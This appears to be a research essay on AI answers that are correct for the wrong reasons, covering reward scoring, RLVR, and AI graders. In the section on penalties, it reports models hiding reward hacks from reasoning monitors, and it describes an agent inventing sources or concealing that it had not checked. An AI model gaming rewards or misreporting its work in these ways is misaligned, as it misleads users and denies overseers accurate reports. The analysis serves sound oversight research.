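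Abou Assi and colleagues attribute the third kind of masking to steps that lose information. They use Voas and Miller's measure, which divides the number of possible inputs to a step by the number of possible outputs. A step that turns five possible values into five different results has a ratio of 1 and passes every error on. A step that turns five values into two has a ratio of 2.5 and can hide errors. By this measure, a long investigation that ends in "yes" or "no" can hide many errors, because very different findings, some of them invented, can lead to the same answer.

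### How often software hides its faults

Abou Assi and colleagues measured coincidental correctness using Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs from six open-source Java projects. For each bug, they added code to the program to record when a test reached the bug and when the bug had corrupted the program's state. They then ran the projects' own tests.

In about 120,000 test runs, the program entered a method (a named block of code) that contained a bug. In 47% of these runs, it reached the bug but the program's state stayed correct. In another 30%, the bug corrupted the state but the test still passed. Fewer than 1% of the runs failed. For every test that failed, 38 passed despite a corrupted state.

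One project, the Closure Compiler, supplied most of those runs. Without it, the ratio drops from 38 to about 7, but the share of runs that passed with a corrupted state hardly changes, at 31%. The choice of denominator matters more. Most tests in a large project never reach the bug, so runs that passed with a corrupted state make up 2.3% of all test runs.

Jahangirova and colleagues studied the same collection, and their results at first seem to show the opposite. They generated new tests aimed at the faulty lines, ran the faulty and corrected versions of each method, and compared the values at matching points. In 258,372 runs of single methods, the fault had a visible effect 54% of the time and corrupted nothing the other 46%. They found no run in which a fault corrupted the state and the corruption disappeared before the method finished.

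The researchers got a different result when they ran a whole program, the Closure Compiler, which rewrites JavaScript files in a more compact form. They ran its faulty and corrected versions on files from popular projects and compared the outputs. In 60 of 528 runs (11.4%), the fault corrupted something during the run but the final output was still correct. All 60 came from four bugs, so the percentage could easily be different for another set.

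A smaller experiment by Abou Assi and colleagues helps reconcile the two studies. They looked for where the corruption vanished in nine faulty versions of two other programs. In every case, it vanished after the faulty function had finished. Corruption therefore seems to survive the short path to the end of a function but disappear along the longer path to the end of the program. In their main data, too, runs that produced correct output despite a corrupted state tended to follow longer paths to the output than runs that failed.

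Jahangirova and colleagues conclude that checking the output is enough when testing a single method, but that testers of whole systems should also check intermediate results. An agent that takes forty steps to reach an answer is more like a whole system. The percentages do not carry over to language models. Even for ordinary software, the earlier studies that Jahangirova and colleagues compared give figures from below 10% to 78%, using different definitions and mostly artificial bugs.

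Lucky passes also make a fault harder to find after it has caused a failure. Abou Assi and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that should return the median of three numbers but has a line that copies the wrong number. Two of the six tests run that line. One fails, and the other passes because the right and wrong numbers are both 3. A common method for locating bugs scores each line by how much more often failing tests run it than passing tests do. It gives the faulty line 0.83 out of 1, but would give it 1 without the lucky pass. Anyone who compares an agent's failed and successful jobs to find out what went wrong may have the same difficulty, since the agent may have skipped the documentation in both.

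### How people judge decisions that turned out well

The calculations above describe a reviewer who gives each correct answer its proper weight, but people tend to give good results too much weight. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome even when the outcome adds nothing to what the judge already knows about the decision.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man whose heart condition causes chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision twice, at widely separated points in the questionnaire, once with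 a successful operation and once with the patient's death. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no but still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four showed the bias.

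Twenty students is a small sample, and some of them remembered their first rating of a case and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap in ratings between the success and failure versions was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original experiment. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

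Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the situation of someone who relies on an agent, because it measured whether people would let somebody else decide for them. They asked 111 students to imagine a partner who chooses between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card wins each of them $20 and a black card wins nothing. One deck is half red, and the proportion in the other, the mystery deck, is unknown. In two versions of the story, the partner draws first from the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary one. Both cards win in one version and lose in the other.

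The partner who loses has made the better decisions. Drawing a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to suspect that it holds few red ones and to switch, while drawing a red card is a reason to stay. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half did not change their minds in either version. When the researchers asked for reasons, many students said it was all luck.

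A result can be good evidence about what the decision maker knew, and a series of results can be evidence about the odds in similar cases. Baron and Hershey do not say that people should ignore such evidence, and the Bayesian programmer is right to use correct answers in the second way. The mistake is to let the outcome affect a judgment when the judge already has the relevant facts. A reviewer who has read a complete log and seen that the agent opened nothing learns nothing more about that step from the correct answer, but will probably think better of the agent anyway. Baron and Hershey also observe that people do not usually investigate policies that turned out well.

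An accidentally correct claim is a kind of near miss, an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss similarly to the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager who failed.

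In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data about failures and gave only one of them an additional paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The researchers concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily inferring, as a rational person might, that each escape meant failure was less likely than they had feared. In the same way, a programmer could accept that an agent makes up one claim in ten and still feel more comfortable with it each time a made-up claim turns out to be true.

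These participants judged physicians, gamblers and project managers, and people who review AI systems may behave differently. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes evidence that the tendency can change. Peter Madsen, a business professor, and colleagues found that people at NASA recognised more near misses when leaders stressed a project's importance and put more emphasis on safety relative to goals such as efficiency.

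How people interpret a near miss also affects their later precautions. Dillon's *Close encounters* summarises later work on natural hazards such as hurricanes, in which people took fewer precautions the next time if they saw a near miss as a disaster avoided, and more if their attention was drawn to the harm that had almost happened. If this holds for AI, a reviewer who finds an invented source behind a true claim should do more than note that the claim is correct but lacks a source. It would be better to tell the programmer that the agent made the source up and would have given the same answer even if the library had lacked the option.

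## How scoring and training reward correct guesses

Developers use scores on answers to choose between models and to train them. If a lucky answer scores as well as a verified one, developers end up choosing models that guess and training models to guess.

### The value of a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students sitting an exam. On most benchmarks, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A date picked at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this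 scoring even a random guess earns more on average than "I don't know".

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 6 right. If each correct answer earns a point and wrong answers lose none, the second model's lucky guesses put it ahead by 76 points to 70, even though it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none.

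A penalty for errors changes the result. If graders deduct k points for a wrong answer, guessing earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the guessing model drops to 52 and loses. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t), so that answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. The table applies this rule to invented accuracy rates for the library agent when it answers from memory.

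| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Obscure library (24%) | All libraries (60%) | Famous library (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.52 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.04 | −0.60 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.60 | −3.00 | 0.60 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

A penalty also makes checking more valuable. The agent was right 98% of the time when it read the documentation. For a famous library, reading adds two percentage points of accuracy, which raises the average score by 0.02 without a penalty and by 0.20 with a penalty of 9. But even with that penalty, the agent that relies on memory earns 0.60, far more than it would by abstaining. Penalties discourage guesses that are likely to be wrong, but a correct answer from memory still earns the same score as one that was checked,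 because the score depends only on the answer.

Kalai and colleagues found few such penalties in popular benchmarks. Nine of the ten they examined marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented details. The researchers want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, because developers seeking a high rank on other benchmarks can ignore those tests. Even when a model has a search tool, right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess if the search finds nothing conclusive.

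### How training reinforces a lucky attempt

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and the result determines how the model's weights change. A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
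3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. An update to the weights makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The update applies to the whole attempt, including every step of reasoning. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a problem, half of them with sound reasoning:

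| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | 9 | 1 | +0.61 |
| **Faulty reasoning** | 3 | 7 | −0.61 |

The average reward is 12/20, or 0.6, and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.4/0.49, or +0.82, and each wrong one has −0.6/0.49, or −1.22. The three faulty attempts that reached the right answer get the same reinforcement as the nine sound ones that did. The update also discourages the one sound attempt that reached a wrong answer, perhaps because the model miscopied its result.

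### From answer labels to step labels

Researchers knew of this problem before RLVR became common. In 2022 Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced STaR, a method that trains a model on its own written reasoning but keeps only the explanations that end in the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it sees the correct answer and writes a new explanation, which the method also keeps if it ends correctly. Training on these explanations improves the model, and the cycle repeats. The researchers noted that the method struggles with yes-or-no questions, where many poor explanations reach the right answer by chance. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about self-improvement in general, since a model may seem to be learning sound reasoning when it is only learning to produce right answers.

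Also in 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on answers with feedback on steps, using school mathematics problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, and feedback on answers needed far less human labelling. But to keep reasoning errors rare in solutions with correct answers, the researchers needed either feedback on steps or a reward model (a model trained to score solutions) that imitated such feedback. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of its solutions with correct answers, compared with 14.0% for the previous best.

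Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues scaled up step feedback in 2023. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of solutions to harder, competition-style problems and used them to train a reward model. When this model picked the best of many solutions to each problem, the chosen solution had the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. This is evidence that step labels help find right answers. The researchers scored the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so the results do not show how many of those solutions were sound.

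Step labels are expensive, and RLVR spread without them. Whether that matters depends on what training on answers does to reasoning over many problems.

### The case that answers are enough

The faulty attempts in the table did worse on average than the sound ones, even though the program never looked at the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, build a theorem on this. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, s the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages are:

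sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

faulty reasoning: −s(α − β)/σ

In the example, s is 0.5, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, which gives +0.61 and −0.61. As long as α is greater than β, training on answers should make sound reasoning more common. Training rewards a lucky correct answer, but the penalties for wrong answers from the same kind of reasoning outweigh that reward.

The theorem requires some variation in the rewards and groups large enough for stable averages. It also requires that α be greater than β, which Wen and colleagues concede may not hold. A model can learn a false association in earlier training that happens to yield the right answer, and reinforcement would then strengthen it.

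Even when the condition holds, the gap can be too small to affect training much. The library agent is right about famous libraries 98% of the time when it reads the documentation and 96% when it does not. If it reads in half of its attempts, the average advantage of reading is 0.06, a tenth of the figure in the example. Training on famous libraries would hardly encourage the agent to open the documentation, and a small bonus for speed could teach it not to. If every attempt in a group is right, all the rewards are equal, so the program reinforces nothing and leaves any faulty reasoning unchanged.

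Wen and colleagues tested their claim against a puzzling result on Pass@K, a common measure of the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the right answer. Models trained by RLVR usually beat the untrained base model on the first attempt, but the base model catches up and sometimes overtakes them when K is large. Yue and colleagues had inferred from this in 2025 that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability and only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

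Pass@K gives credit for lucky guesses, though, and these become more likely as K grows. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its chain of thought and its answer are correct. In the group of 20 attempts above, Pass@1 is 12/20, or 0.60, and CoT-Pass@1 is 9/20, or 0.45. Pass@3 is 0.95 and CoT-Pass@3 is 0.86.

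They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, on five sets of problems. The base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their answers. The gap was smaller on two easier sets because the base model already solved most of their problems within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems with free-form answers.

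The researchers also trained a model themselves, and the share of its right answers that had correct reasoning rose from the first steps of training. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but much of the reasoning behind those answers was still faulty. That fits the formula, since groups with almost no wrong answers provide little training signal. On the harder questions, the share of right answers grew faster than the share of those answers with correct reasoning.

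These results depend on how the reasoning was judged. People could not read so many long solutions, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge each one several times, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. The gap on AIME remained even when they required every verdict to be favourable. But *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models often accept flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer, so the true share of sound solutions may be lower for both models.

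### Later evidence

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, got a less encouraging result from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model that answers questions about images. They checked whether the model's written reasoning supported its final answer. In one failure, the reasoning arrived at −11 but the model gave the correct answer, 10. Training on answers alone raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses with a correct answer that matched the reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. The share with a correct answer that the reasoning did not support rose from 1.7% to 6.2%, which accounts for nearly the whole gain in accuracy.

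This does not refute the theorem. The theorem assumes that sound reasoning is more likely to end in a right answer, and it does not establish how far the benefit carries over to new questions. The models, tasks and standards of judgement also differ.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use the reasoning they write. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. If the answer was already settled before the reasoning began, the reasoning did not produce it. They also tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

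Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only final answers. The answer's dependence on the reasoning fell in 19 kinds, and a second model's ability to rely on the reasoning alone fell in 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the puzzles where both ended up low, training the model to answer directly, with no written reasoning, worked about as well. For example, in a task about manipulating a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A reader may find no errors in such a plan and still learn nothing about how the model reached its answer.

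Other researchers still dispute whether RLVR improves reasoning. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that on borderline problems, training can commit a model to a wrong approach before it samples the rare right one, so the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. That comparison uses Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts gives the correct answer, so lucky answers from the base model may explain part of the difference. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes from a study of arithmetic that training improves a model's outputs without reshaping how it represents reasoning errors internally.

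The combined evidence supports Wen and colleagues on difficult mathematics, where a faulty solution seldom ends in the right answer. It gives much less reason for confidence where questions are easy to guess or a shortcut works nearly as well as a proper method, as when an agent answers questions about popular libraries.

### Rewarding the reasoning too

Jia and colleagues tried to fix the problem by ranking the attempts that reached the right answer. A language model compares all such attempts at a question and sorts them by the quality of their reasoning, with ties allowed. Better attempts then gain up to half a point of reward and worse ones lose up to half a point, while attempts with wrong answers still get 0.

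Among the 20 attempts above, a perfect judge would put the nine sound solutions in the top rank and the three lucky ones below. Under the researchers' formula, each sound solution would earn 1.14 points and each lucky one 0.59. The average over all 20 attempts would remain 0.60, so the lucky solutions would fall just below it and training would no longer reinforce them. In the researchers' experiment, ranking raised accuracy to 55.9%, or 54.7% when counting only answers that matched their reasoning. A reward model that graded steps one at a time scored 49.1% and 46.8%, worse than answer-only training on both measures, so the value of feedback on steps depends on the quality of the grader.

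When Yu and colleagues added rewards for their two measures, the model used its reasoning and a second model could follow it, with no loss of accuracy. A short round of training on good worked examples before RLVR also helped. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that rewarding only the reasoning steps raised small models' share of correct answers from 0.33 to 0.64. A reward weighted 90% towards steps and 10% towards answers produced the largest share of well-formed reasoning, 0.60, though on only 45 questions.

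Another approach gives the grader a marking scheme for each problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that training with these schemes beat training on answers alone. The "miracle steps" of its title are sudden jumps to a right answer that the preceding reasoning does not support, and the model often seems to have recalled the answer. A more capable model wrote the marking schemes, and people had to filter them, so the method is hard to extend to problems that no available model can solve.

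In mathematics, training can avoid relying on unreliable graders. If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, and a proof with a gap fails. Rewarding proofs that pass then rewards valid reasoning, at least as far as the formal statement captures the original problem. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that translating ordinary problems into formal languages was a serious obstacle. Most claims an agent makes about the world, such as what a web page said, have no formal proof.

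### Penalties that hide the fault

In one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it was taking a shortcut. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacks, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that returns the exact outputs a test expects without computing them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result of this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

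In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while hacking-related features of its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

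If the 26% rise applied to the number of hacks, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A reviewer who counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while hacks became more common and harder to find.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. The figures Cheng quotes do not show that the penalty also caused the increase in hacking, since rewards alone can encourage hacking.

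A model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the words that reveal it. Leaving out the words may take a much smaller change, and it keeps the reward that the shortcut earns. Similarly, if developers penalised the library agent for writing "I have not looked", it might start opening the documentation, or it might simply stop admitting that it hadn't. The penalty would then have turned an honest guess into one that looks like a finding. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect whether people can still monitor a model's reasoning.

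Rewards for sound mathematical reasoning are also based on what a model writes, so a model could learn to write steps that only look sound to the grader. But a valid proof is valid however the model found it, whereas the sentence "I checked the documentation" establishes nothing unless the agent did so. A developer who wants the agent to check can reward the call that opens the documentation, as recorded in the software's log, because the agent cannot change that record by wording its answer differently. The agent might then learn to open the page and ignore it, so the reward would also have to depend on whether the agent's answer changes when the page's contents change.

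## Correct answers with faulty reasoning, and why reviewers pass them

In 1973 the education researcher Stanley Erlwanger published *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, a study of Benny, a 12-year-old American pupil. Children at his school worked through mathematics booklets at their own pace and moved on when they scored about 80% on a test, which an aide marked against an answer key. Benny's teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

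Erlwanger interviewed Benny and asked how he got his answers. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5. To add decimals, he added the digits and gave the result as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total, so he got 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. Counting places this way is correct for multiplication, where 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.12, so a page of multiplication problems would not have exposed his mistake. The key showed only which answers matched, and Benny had come to see mathematics as a search for the answers in the key.

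### How often correct answers hide faulty reasoning

Language models usually write out their steps, so a reviewer can look for faults like Benny's without an interview. Wang and colleagues had people go step by step through solutions to competition mathematics problems. A solution with the right answer counted as faulty if it skipped essential steps, made a logical or calculation error, or misunderstood a concept or the problem. The readers could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, and they accepted solutions where the model corrected its own mistake.

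In one faulty solution, a model needed the whole-number part of 1 + ∛2 + ∛4. It calculated the sum as about 3.318. The true value is about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.

On 90 AIME problems, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct reached 4 of its 25 correct answers (16.0%) through faulty solutions. A model of the same size whose training rewarded only final answers did so for 7 of 27 (25.9%). The difference of three solutions could be chance. Faults were also more common on harder sets of problems.

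Advani (2026) reports much higher rates in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*. Advani collected 10,734 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. AI judges scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong, and Advani called a trace flawed if its average was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% to 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model.

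The cut-off treats short and long solutions differently. One wrong step in four gives an average of 0.75, so the trace counts as flawed, but one wrong step in five gives 0.80, which passes. The judges may also have been too strict. The supplement includes a prompt for judging whether the supplied context fully supports each step, so a judge could reject a true step that relied on general knowledge. The main text and supplement also describe different judges and settings for generating answers, so it is hard to know exactly what the percentages measure.

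Yeadon and colleagues labelled physics solutions from stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Of the 154 solutions that reached a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. Physicists labelled about three quarters of the solutions, and two AI models separately debated every one. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

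*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) used a program to recalculate the arithmetic that 11 models displayed in their solutions to engineering problems. The program flagged a slip in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. Of the 189 flagged slips that an expert ruled on, 171 were real. The model with the highest rate also displayed the most arithmetic, about ten checkable calculations per solution, compared with three for the model with the lowest rate.

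| Study | Models and questions | Who or what found the faults | Correct answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two small models, competition mathematics | People | 16.0% and 25.9% |
| Advani | Three small models, mixed questions | AI judges | 50% to 69% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three advanced models, difficult physics | Physicists and AI models | 16% |
| Gull and colleagues | Eleven models, engineering | A program that checks arithmetic | 0.6% to 23.2% |

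The studies used different models and questions, but they also counted different things. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false statement, even one that the model later corrected, and then sorted the 24 cases by the part the error played:

- In 8, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach.
- In 7, the error was in a side claim that the answer did not need.
- In 7, it was a numerical or algebraic mistake that did not change the answer.
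- In 2, the argument for the answer failed.

Wang and colleagues' readers would have accepted the repaired errors and could have ignored many of the false side claims. Without those two groups, 9 of the 154 correct answers (6%) would count as faulty. Only the last 2 (1.3%) were right by luck, meaning that the solution gave no valid argument. One of those questions asked whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted to a violin's bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

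Wang and colleagues' definition of a fault is broader in one respect, because it includes skipping essential steps. Yeadon and colleagues counted an omitted derivation as a fault only if it led to a false statement.

Even with a fixed definition, reviewers disagree. In the physics study, the physicists and the AI debate agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 95.6% of solutions, and on whether the reasoning contained an error for 79.3%. When both found an error, they named the same first false step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% if steps were picked at random. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with correct answers but errors in their reasoning. The people who set the labels could see the correct answers, which may have led them to miss subtle errors, so 24 could be too low. Wang and colleagues give no figure for agreement between their readers.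 Advani's AI judges agreed moderately well with one another (0.657 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

### Flaws inserted behind correct answers

Natural errors are few and their labels disputed, so Sun and colleagues made their own. They started with school and competition mathematics problems that had sound solutions, and altered them in one of four ways that left the final answer unchanged:

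- **Missing premise:** they removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information the question no longer gave.
- **Shuffled reasoning:** they put the steps in a random order.
- **Missing reasoning:** they deleted an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning:** they had a language model write a solution that asserted the answer in learned-sounding language without deriving it.

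This produced 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers. Nine AI models graded them from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct, and the researchers counted any lower grade as detecting the flaw. The models also graded two control sets, one of sound solutions with right answers and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers. Finally, they solved the original problems. A group of 195 American adults did the same four tasks on a smaller set of problems.

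| Task | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or higher | 80.8% |
| Accept a sound solution with a right answer | 90.5% or higher | 83.1% |
| Reject a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or higher | 80.3% |
| Reject a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

In the last row, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored lowest and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. GPT-5 scored 51.6%. The controls rule out the simplest explanations, because the same models could solve the problems and rarely gave full marks to a flawed solution when its answer was wrong.

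Claude Fable 5 scored higher than people did, even though the models' set included competition problems, which the models found harder to grade, and people saw only school-level ones. Sun and colleagues focus on the gap between solving and grading. People did only about 6 percentage points worse at rejecting the altered solutions than at solving problems, while even Claude Fable 5 did at least 11 points worse. People also spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading the altered solutions than when solving problems.

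### How the right answer influences the grader

The graders had no answer key, but they could easily work out the answers. Sun and colleagues used another model to classify what the graders wrote as they worked. For a substantial fraction of the altered solutions, graders solved the problem themselves and then confirmed that the student's answer matched. Some missed the flaw, while others noticed something odd and made up a justification for it.

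In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The altered solution showed that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gave the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the last 15. DeepSeek R1 detected the gap but inferred that the student must have used the 15 miles "internally".

These classifications are rough. When the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, they agreed with the model's labels about three quarters of the time. A grader's written reasoning may also differ from the computation behind its verdict, so Sun and colleagues tested the influence of the answer directly by changing the model's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each word. They worked with four models whose weights are public:

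1. They took flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted.
2. They raised the final answer by one, so that 25 would become 26, and recorded the model's activations at that point in the text.
3. They gave the model the original solution again, but replaced its activations at the answer with the recorded ones.

When the researchers replaced the activations in every layer, the model processed the right answer on the page as if it were wrong, and 52% to 86% of the verdicts changed from valid to invalid. Changing the printed answer itself changed 51% to 87% of them. The reasoning on the page was the same throughout, so the answer must have influenced the verdict. For some models, the change may have been justified, because the new answer no longer matched the solution's last step.

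Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a similar pattern when models judged their own work. They asked ten models to write a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, then asked each model to assess what it had written. The two responses agreed less often than when both the answer and the explanation were supposed to be wrong (0.58 compared with 0.79, where 0 is chance). Part of the difference may be because models are worse at writing a wrong explanation for a right answer.

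### Models that grade each step

Process reward models, which score individual steps, have similar trouble. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step. Neither a larger version nor another process reward model did better overall on the flawed solutions with right answers.

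Sun and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that a step can be true on its own but not follow from the earlier steps, and a grader that gives too little weight to them will accept it. The other possible cause is how developers label training data. To avoid paying people to label steps, they often have a language model complete a solution many times from a given step, and score the step by how often the final answer is right. A capable model can repair a gap or an error along the way, so a faulty step may receive a high score. A grader meant to judge steps is then trained on labels that depend on final answers.

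### Whether a shuffled or skipped step is a flaw

In one problem, a viewer watches a 52-hour show over five days. Every calculation in the shuffled solution is right, but the solution uses Thursday's 11 hours before working them out. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks. A lenient teacher might do the same, since a reader can put the steps back in order and recover a valid argument.

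The instructions did not allow such leniency. They included an example of a shuffled solution that scored 1 out of 3, and they listed logical leaps among the significant errors. A model that gave full marks to a shuffled solution was therefore not following its instructions, whether or not the marking scheme was a good one.

Missing steps are more debatable, because every written solution leaves something out. People given the same instructions did little better than chance on them, and Yeadon and colleagues' rules would not count most such omissions as errors. A missing premise is a clearer fault. If the question no longer gives the number of students in a class but the solution still uses 24, that number is made up.

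Some of the circular solutions check the answer, even though they don't derive it. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to one about a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution contained invented principles, but also a correct check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles.

The models caught most of the circular solutions and did worst on missing steps, the most debatable category, so their overall scores depend heavily on it. The experiment is strong evidence that a right answer makes graders more lenient than their instructions allow, but weaker evidence of how often they accept actually invalid arguments.

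In a less ambiguous test, Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules behind correct answers to engineering problems. A misstated rule is false no matter how lenient the reader is, yet four AI judges marked at most about a third of them as errors. The program that checks arithmetic caught none, because the calculations were correct.

### Reviewers who know the answer

Many tests of AI reviewers give the reviewer the correct answer along with the solution. To see whether this helps, Yeadon and colleagues had eight AI models look for the first false step in each physics solution. In the blind condition, the reviewer saw only the problem and the solution. In the trusted-answer condition, it also saw the correct answer, with a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

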